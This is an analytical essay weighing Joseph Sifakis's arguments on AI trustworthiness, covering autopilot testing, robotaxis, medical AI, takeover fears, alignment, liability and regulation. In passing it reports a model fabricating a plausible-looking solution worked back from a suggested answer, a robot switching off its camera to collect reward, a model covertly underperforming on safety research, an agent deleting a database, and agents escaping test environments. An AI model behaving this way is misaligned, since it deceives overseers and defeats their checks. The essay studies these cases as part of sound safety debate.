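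The simulator also gave the autopilots the positions of the other vehicles, so they did not have to recognise anything. Most of the mistakes therefore probably came from conventional decision-making software, so they are weak evidence against neural networks in particular.

The group's later work addresses this gap. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four autopilots in which neural networks handle everything from sensor input to steering, and found safety problems in all of them. Six months later, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) checked all eight autopilots against Sifakis's rule that a rational agent that passes a hard test should also pass an easier one, such as the same merge with the approaching car further away. Engineers rely on this rule when they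 test only the worst cases.

Five of the eight autopilots broke the rule by failing an easier case after passing a harder one. They included all four AI autopilots, which did this in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the situations where the fault appeared. Of the four conventional autopilots, only Apollo did it, in 3.9% of lane changes. Sifakis wrote in 2026 that AI driving agents are not rational in this sense, but he cited the 2024 study, which had found such safety failures only in Apollo. The 2025 results support his claim much better, though they don't show how commercial robotaxis behave, since the group tested none. Li and colleagues accepted in 2024 that people may expect industrial autopilots to be more trustworthy than open-source ones, but thought that real-life experience agreed with their results.

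The group's other complaint is less convincing. They want a car that can stop safely from one speed to be able to stop safely from every lower speed it passes through while braking. Apollo can stop from 20 metres per second in 50 metres, and covers the last 20.4 metres of that after slowing to 15. Yet it needs 31.7 metres to stop if it starts braking at 15 metres per second. Li and colleagues found inconsistencies of this kind in seven of the eight autopilots. But Apollo applies its brakes gradually, so a car already braking hard at 15 metres per second is in a different state from one that has just started to brake. The inconsistency makes more work for testers, but it is not irrational.

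The 2024 study recommended that AI handle only perception and that conventional software make the decisions. A milder version would let a neural network propose a manoeuvre and have a small, verified program check the two inequalities before the car moves. Nobody would need to understand how the network chose the manoeuvre, just as nobody needs to understand how Claude found a proof that Lean has checked. This is one of the strongest replies to Sifakis, and it is close to his own engineering tradition. However, the program gets its distances from a perception network, and if that network misses a motorcycle, the program will approve the merge. Nobody knows how to write such inequalities for a conversation with a patient.

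### Robotaxis on real streets

Companies often cite the distance their cars have covered as evidence of safety. Sifakis has long objected to this when the distance is simulated. In his Vienna slides, he criticised Waymo, Google's sister company, for announcing 10 billion simulated miles in 2019, because nobody had shown how those miles corresponded to real roads and weather.

Li and colleagues extended the objection to any count of incidents per mile, because a car can follow another a long way on a motorway without facing a difficult decision. Even a merge can be a weak test. Suppose two cars approach at the same speed and can collide only within five metres of the point where their roads meet. If their distances from that point differ by more than ten metres, they will miss each other even if one driver ignores the other.

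This argument works well against simulated miles and short tests, but it is weaker against crash records from real streets. A car that merges recklessly may avoid a crash once, but it will not avoid one over a million merges. Waymo has published comparisons in which its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The company makes these comparisons itself, and they depend on its estimate of the human crash rate and cover only the places where it operates. Still, they count injury crashes on real roads, and Sifakis has no comparable evidence that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers in those areas.

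His argument is stronger for failures that crash counts miss. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars blocked roads. Sifakis says that a fleet held up an intersection for hours because each car followed its own optimisation algorithm. Waymo said instead that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. On that account, the cause was the cars' shared dependence on a few people rather than each car optimising its own route. Either way, many cars got stuck at the same time for the same reason, which seldom happens with human drivers. The incident also illustrates a point Sifakis made to 吴 in October 2026, that proving each manoeuvre safe does not prove that a sequence of them is safe.

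### Honesty and other hidden properties

Everything so far concerns behavioural properties, which a tester can judge from what goes into a system and what comes out. Sifakis says that people also want AI to have cognitive properties, such as honesty and responsibility, and that these depend on what the system knows and why it acts. He defines a dishonest agent x as one for which

$$says(x, p) \land knows(x, \neg p)$$

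In Sifakis's account, an agent lies if it says something it knows is false. If a chatbot says that the Earth is flat, we can't tell from its words alone whether it is lying or mistaken. Similarly, an agent acts irresponsibly if it does something it knows its rules forbid.

This leads him to reject much of the talk about ethical AI. When Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a truck and the driver died, he writes, the system had a safety fault and made no ethical choice. He says the same of chatbots that explain how to build a bomb. Anyone could check whether an agent is honest only if engineers can inspect its knowledge and rules, which is why his own design has an explicit knowledge store.

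He goes too far in saying that behaviour cannot settle such questions. Courts regularly use emails, contradictions and what a person said to others to decide whether that person lied, although nobody can read the store of knowledge in the person's head. Testers can similarly question a model in settings where it has more or less reason to mislead. An explicit store of knowledge wouldn't remove the difficulty either, because someone would still have to decide whether an ambiguous sentence asserts p. This is the same interpretation problem that made language non-technical.

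Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity represents, offers another way to examine a model's reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it could not do, along with a suggested answer. The model wrote out what looked like a normal solution, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, choosing steps that would lead to it. This comes close to the gap between saying and knowing in Sifakis's formula, and it appeared in an ordinary language model with no explicit knowledge store. However, the researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Checks with that coverage might catch some false explanations, but could not certify that a model is honest.

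### The medical exam

Sifakis expects AI to pass final medical exams as well as students do, but says this would not make it fit to practise. An exam measures knowledge, while a doctor also needs empathy, judgment, accountability and the ability to explain decisions. A doctor who breaks the rules can also be punished, whereas jailing a machine makes no sense.

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a study, published in *Science*, that used a harder test than an exam. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

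Deciding what to ask and which test to order takes some of the judgment that Sifakis says exams leave out, so these results weaken his argument but do not defeat it. A simulated patient will leave out an embarrassing symptom, panic or get worse because of a needless procedure only if someone has written that into the case. The study measured diagnosis, which is only part of a doctor's work.

The next step would be a clinical trial with real patients. That might be enough, since Sifakis's own table shows that he accepts statistical evidence for a vaccine, which has no empathy and cannot explain itself. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If patients reliably did better when their doctors used an AI, it would be odd to withhold it because it can't be punished. In Sifakis's favour, a vaccine stays the same after its trial, while companies update their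 models and doctors may start asking them about cases unlike any in the trial.

### "Good enough"

Sifakis calls the idea that AI is "good enough" for some critical work a "dangerous lure". He says nobody should use a system where trust is essential unless someone can verify that it has the cognitive properties trust requires.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued nearly the opposite for the RAND Corporation in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They estimated that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would usually lead to more deaths than introducing cars only somewhat safer than human drivers. By the figures above, a car with half the human rate of fatal crashes would still miss Sifakis's standard by a factor of about 17. But about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and replacing every human driver with such cars would prevent around 20,000 of those deaths.

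That reply requires good evidence that the cars are safer, and driving can supply it. Crashes are common enough to count and compare with the record of human drivers, and a company can start with a few streets and stop if things go badly. His warning is more persuasive for a system that controls a national power grid or a nuclear plant. Serious failures there are too rare to provide a useful record, and the first one might be the disaster that the tests were supposed to rule out.

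## How does he answer both AGI promoters and those who fear catastrophe?

Some people fear that AI may become so capable that humans lose control of it for good, and some think it could end the human species. Sifakis rejects this fear for much the same reason that he rejects the promise of AGI. He thinks both sides assume that machines are bound to surpass us and disagree only about whether that will be good.

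### One story with two endings

In his Vienna slides, Sifakis called the "ultra-intelligence" of machines a mythology in which people may end up as the machines' pets. In a podcast interview, Decoded's *The Man Who Proved Systems Could Be Trusted*, he said very famous people promote this myth partly as marketing and partly to spread technological determinism, the belief that technology drives history and people only follow. If a takeover is inevitable, nobody is responsible for building the dangerous system.

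Sifakis made the charge more specific in his talk of 20 October 2026. Besides the abilities he had already conceded, he granted that agents can even write their own goals, and that attacks and break-ins at critical infrastructure keep happening. He said people have built on these facts a popular tale in which agents evolve by themselves, become superintelligent and then seek survival and domination. He said the real danger lies in this debate, where the tale gives some companies an excuse to deploy systems that go beyond what is safe and lets developers escape part of their responsibility.

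The charge of determinism fits people who call superintelligence inevitable, but not those who ask governments to stop or delay AI development, because they must believe people can still choose.

His account of motives also suggests that the fear is found mainly among those who profit from it. Zachioti (2026), in *Δασκαλάκης (ΜΙΤ): Ο κίνδυνος να χάσει ο άνθρωπος τον έλεγχο*, reported that Constantinos Daskalakis, a professor of computer science at MIT, considers the danger of losing control real, not hypothetical. According to the article's summary, Daskalakis points to systems that can run code and work together without people, and wants strict safeguards. Γραβάνης (2026), in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, wrote in the same month that a serious group of leading AI scientists thinks a catastrophic loss of control is possible if someone builds a superhuman and highly autonomous AI.

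Scientists can share a mistaken belief, so their agreement is not evidence that the catastrophe is likely. But marketing is a poor explanation of why a university professor believes in it. Daskalakis also starts from facts about agents that Sifakis accepts, so they disagree mostly about what those facts imply.

### What would it mean to align a machine?

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behavior match what people want. In 2023 Sifakis said the term "rings hollow". He argued that nobody understands how human will arises or how people weigh their values when they decide, so he did not see what it could mean to align a chatbot with either.

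In his September 2026 paper, Sifakis added a second argument. People have needs of their own and sometimes break rules to meet them, but a machine's "needs" are whatever its developers specify. If developers give a car a rule against running red lights and it runs one, the car has a safety fault. If they allow exceptions, engineers can predict and verify those too. Punishing the car would not work either, because it would only record a negative score in what he calls a fictional value system. He therefore questions how far it makes sense to align machines with human values.

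Much alignment research has a more modest aim. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Sifakis lists among his references, describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. The robot might switch off its own camera to earn the reward without cleaning. Its makers don't need a theory of the human will to know that they didn't want this, and writing a better reward is an ordinary engineering problem.

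His second argument describes the agent he would like to build, with its rules in an explicit store. It doesn't describe today's agents, whose behaviour, according to the same paper, emerges from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, then have to find out what kind of system they have made. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Sifakis could call this a plain safety fault and hold OpenAI responsible, but the label would not make the fault easier to detect, and finding such faults is a large part of what alignment researchers do.

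### The danger he does fear

Sifakis describes a different catastrophe that would not require machines to be cleverer than their makers. The Vienna slides end with the possibility that people become enslaved to computers, either because managing them has grown too complex or out of laziness and "for convenience".

In December 2025, Sifakis again warned that people who hand over judgment and decisions to AI risk weakening their judgment, free will and sense of responsibility (Li, Zheng and Cheng, 2025, *Dialogue with Turing Award winner*). He worried most about students who let AI do their homework, and said that nobody becomes a better athlete by having a machine run in their place. In his 2026 article for the Chinese science forum, he compared this change with the way levers and engines made muscle power less necessary. That was no tragedy, but he thinks the ability to choose and act responsibly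 is central to being human. He proposes tutoring agents that coach students without giving them ready-made solutions. He told Decoded that the law should regulate young people's use of AI as it regulates alcohol and tobacco.

He cites no studies for this, but some support him. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely removed the harm, which is good evidence for the kind of tutor he proposes.

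Experts may be at risk too. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

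This fear overlaps with the fear of losing control more than Sifakis suggests. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work for which institutions now depend on them. In their scenario, no AI has to seize power, and each step looks convenient. Age limits like those on alcohol would do little to prevent this, because institutions staffed by adults can also have the problem Sifakis describes, as when a tax office can no longer run without AI.

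### Are agents better at breaking than at building?

In the October talk, Sifakis called the gap between agents' destructive and constructive abilities a "destruction-construction asymmetry". He said agents fail, for example, in real-life situations and at managing a business.

Much of this asymmetry comes from the tasks and would apply to people as well. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a way into a computer network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting in at least once in 500 attempts is

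$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Now suppose an agent builds a system of 500 parts, gets each part right 99% of the time, and needs all of them to work. Its chance of success is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

An attacker who usually fails is still dangerous, because a single success can do harm. A builder may need to succeed almost every time for the work to be useful. Testing and verification differ in a similar way in Sifakis's own field, since one failed test can reveal a fault but verification has to cover every case.

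Builders can escape this arithmetic if they can check each part quickly and reliably, because they can then retry the parts that fail. A proof checker does this for mathematics, which helps explain how AI could construct the proofs of November 2026, the clearest counterexamples to his claim. A manager has no such checker and may need a year to discover that a new employee was a bad choice. It is therefore more useful to distinguish work by whether someone can check it quickly. Agents should improve fastest at tasks like building software, where tests are quick to run, and more slowly at running companies.

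If Sifakis were right about the asymmetry, there would be more reason for alarm, because an agent doesn't need common sense or general intelligence to shut down a hospital's computers. He partly accepts this. He told 吴 on 21 October that groups of agents may be better than people at finding flaws in complex digital infrastructure, and that the security risk deserves attention.

In the same interview, he said that when a company demonstrates that its agents can find vulnerabilities and organise an attack, it may also be pressuring the public and governments to be impressed by its power. He compared this to blackmail. The comparison is loose, because blackmail involves a demand and he names none. A demonstration can also be both self-serving and accurate. If outsiders can repeat it, they can judge the danger without guessing at the company's motives, and the software's owners can start fixing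 the vulnerabilities.

### Who should pay for the harm?

His main remedy is liability. A person who attacks a computer network can go to prison. He told 吴 that if an AI agent does the same, its developers must not escape responsibility by saying that it acted autonomously, was too clever or behaved unpredictably. Nobody should use an unsafe system, and if a system causes harm, those responsible must be held liable.

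Companies need such a push. Sifakis told Decoded that making a system ten times more reliable can multiply its cost by 1,000. That can't hold for every tenfold improvement, since by his own figures going from ordinary software to a flight controller takes five of them, which would multiply the cost by 10¹⁵. But even a far smaller increase gives a company a reason to sell the less reliable version unless someone makes it pay for failures.

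Liability works well for losses that money can repair, such as a case Sifakis's paper cites from a press report, in which an AI agent deleted a company's entire database. It works badly when the harm exceeds what the liable company owns. Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion runs a yearly risk of one in 1,000 of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can pay at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would save money by refusing a $2 billion precaution that removed the whole risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. For harm that nobody can undo, such as mass deaths, payment comes too late however much the company owns.

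Sifakis also leaves open who counts as the developer. In his 2026 article he praises open AI tools and platforms, but once a company releases a model for anyone to download, other people can change it and remove its safeguards. In his September paper he says that criminals who use AI are clearly liable, and that their crime may also raise doubts about the system's security. He doesn't explain how a court should divide the blame between them and the developer.

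### Independent regulators, and his own interests

Besides liability, Sifakis wants regulators who act before anyone gets hurt. In his Vienna slides, he pointed out that independent bodies enforce safety standards for products from toasters to planes, but not for most software. He also complained there that American authorities let manufacturers of autonomous cars and medical devices certify their own products. In October 2026 he criticised the United States for refusing regulation and relying on companies and markets, and credited China and the European Union with trying to prevent harm.

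He overstates the contrast. American carmakers have certified their own ordinary cars for decades, and the road-safety agency he lists as a model of oversight mostly intervenes later, through recalls. The European Union's AI Act also lets providers assess many high-risk systems themselves.

China's new rules for self-driving cars come closer to what he wants. 肖 (2026) reports in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* that China published a compulsory safety standard in August that takes effect in July 2027. A draft traffic law would also hold manufacturers and importers responsible for violations that happen while a car is driving itself. The draft puts the burden on the company, as Sifakis recommends, but neither measure is in force yet.

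Sifakis is not neutral on these matters. He gave the interview to 吴 at the launch of a robotaxi research project by Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company. 新浪财经's *图灵奖得主Joseph Sifakis出任首席科学顾问，曹操出行加速AI转型* (2026) reported that Caocao had appointed him chief scientific adviser of its AI centre on 29 June. The company plans to expand from around a hundred robotaxis to 100,000 by 2030, so it benefits if people believe that China regulates such cars well and if nobody slows their rollout. This doesn't make him wrong, and strict liability would cost Caocao money too. But he distrusts what American companies say about AI because of their interests, and readers can apply the same test to him.

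### A slowdown or stricter rules?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. When asked about such proposals in October, Sifakis told 吴 that he did not favour slowing technical progress to make AI safe, and that the problem to solve was responsibility. He does accept delay as a side effect of regulation, and told 肖 that China's rules might slow the technology down but would be an advantage in the long run.

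Amodei detailed his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Sifakis and Amodei agree on more than their language suggests, since both want binding rules and outside scrutiny, and neither wants to stop AI research. Amodei's request for a government veto also counts against the theory that talk of danger serves as an excuse to deploy. Sifakis could answer that large companies can afford rules that would ruin smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar accusation when he called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Sacks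 belongs to the political camp that Sifakis blames for the lack of regulation, so suspicion of the companies' motives does not settle what governments should do.

Sifakis and Amodei differ over when the danger begins. Sifakis's rule against using unsafe systems applies most naturally when a company puts a product into service. Amodei's waiting period would apply earlier, while the new model is still inside the laboratory. If an agent can escape from a test environment, as Sifakis says some have, it can do harm before anyone has sold it. Sifakis could cover this case by counting work inside the laboratory as use, but his rule would then be stricter than Amodei's, because no model could do that work until someone had shown it to be safe. Sifakis thinks nobody yet knows how to show that, so he would have little reason to expect 90 days of testing to be enough.

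He would also object to how companies now admit outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, each within an agreed scope. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

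Sifakis told 吴 that it is unacceptable for the people who develop a system to decide whether it is safe, and he rejected evaluation bodies set up by AI companies. His objection to company-created evaluators doesn't strictly apply to METR, because Anthropic did not create it. But his objection to developers judging their own systems does apply, since each company still chooses its evaluators and decides what to do about their findings. He would add that evaluators who only watch a model's behaviour cannot establish its cognitive properties, such as honesty.

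A government inspector without access to the model would be more independent than METR but learn much less. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside laboratories by law could combine independence with access if the companies did not choose the evaluators. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, but a bank cannot pick its examiners, and they report to an authority that can close it.
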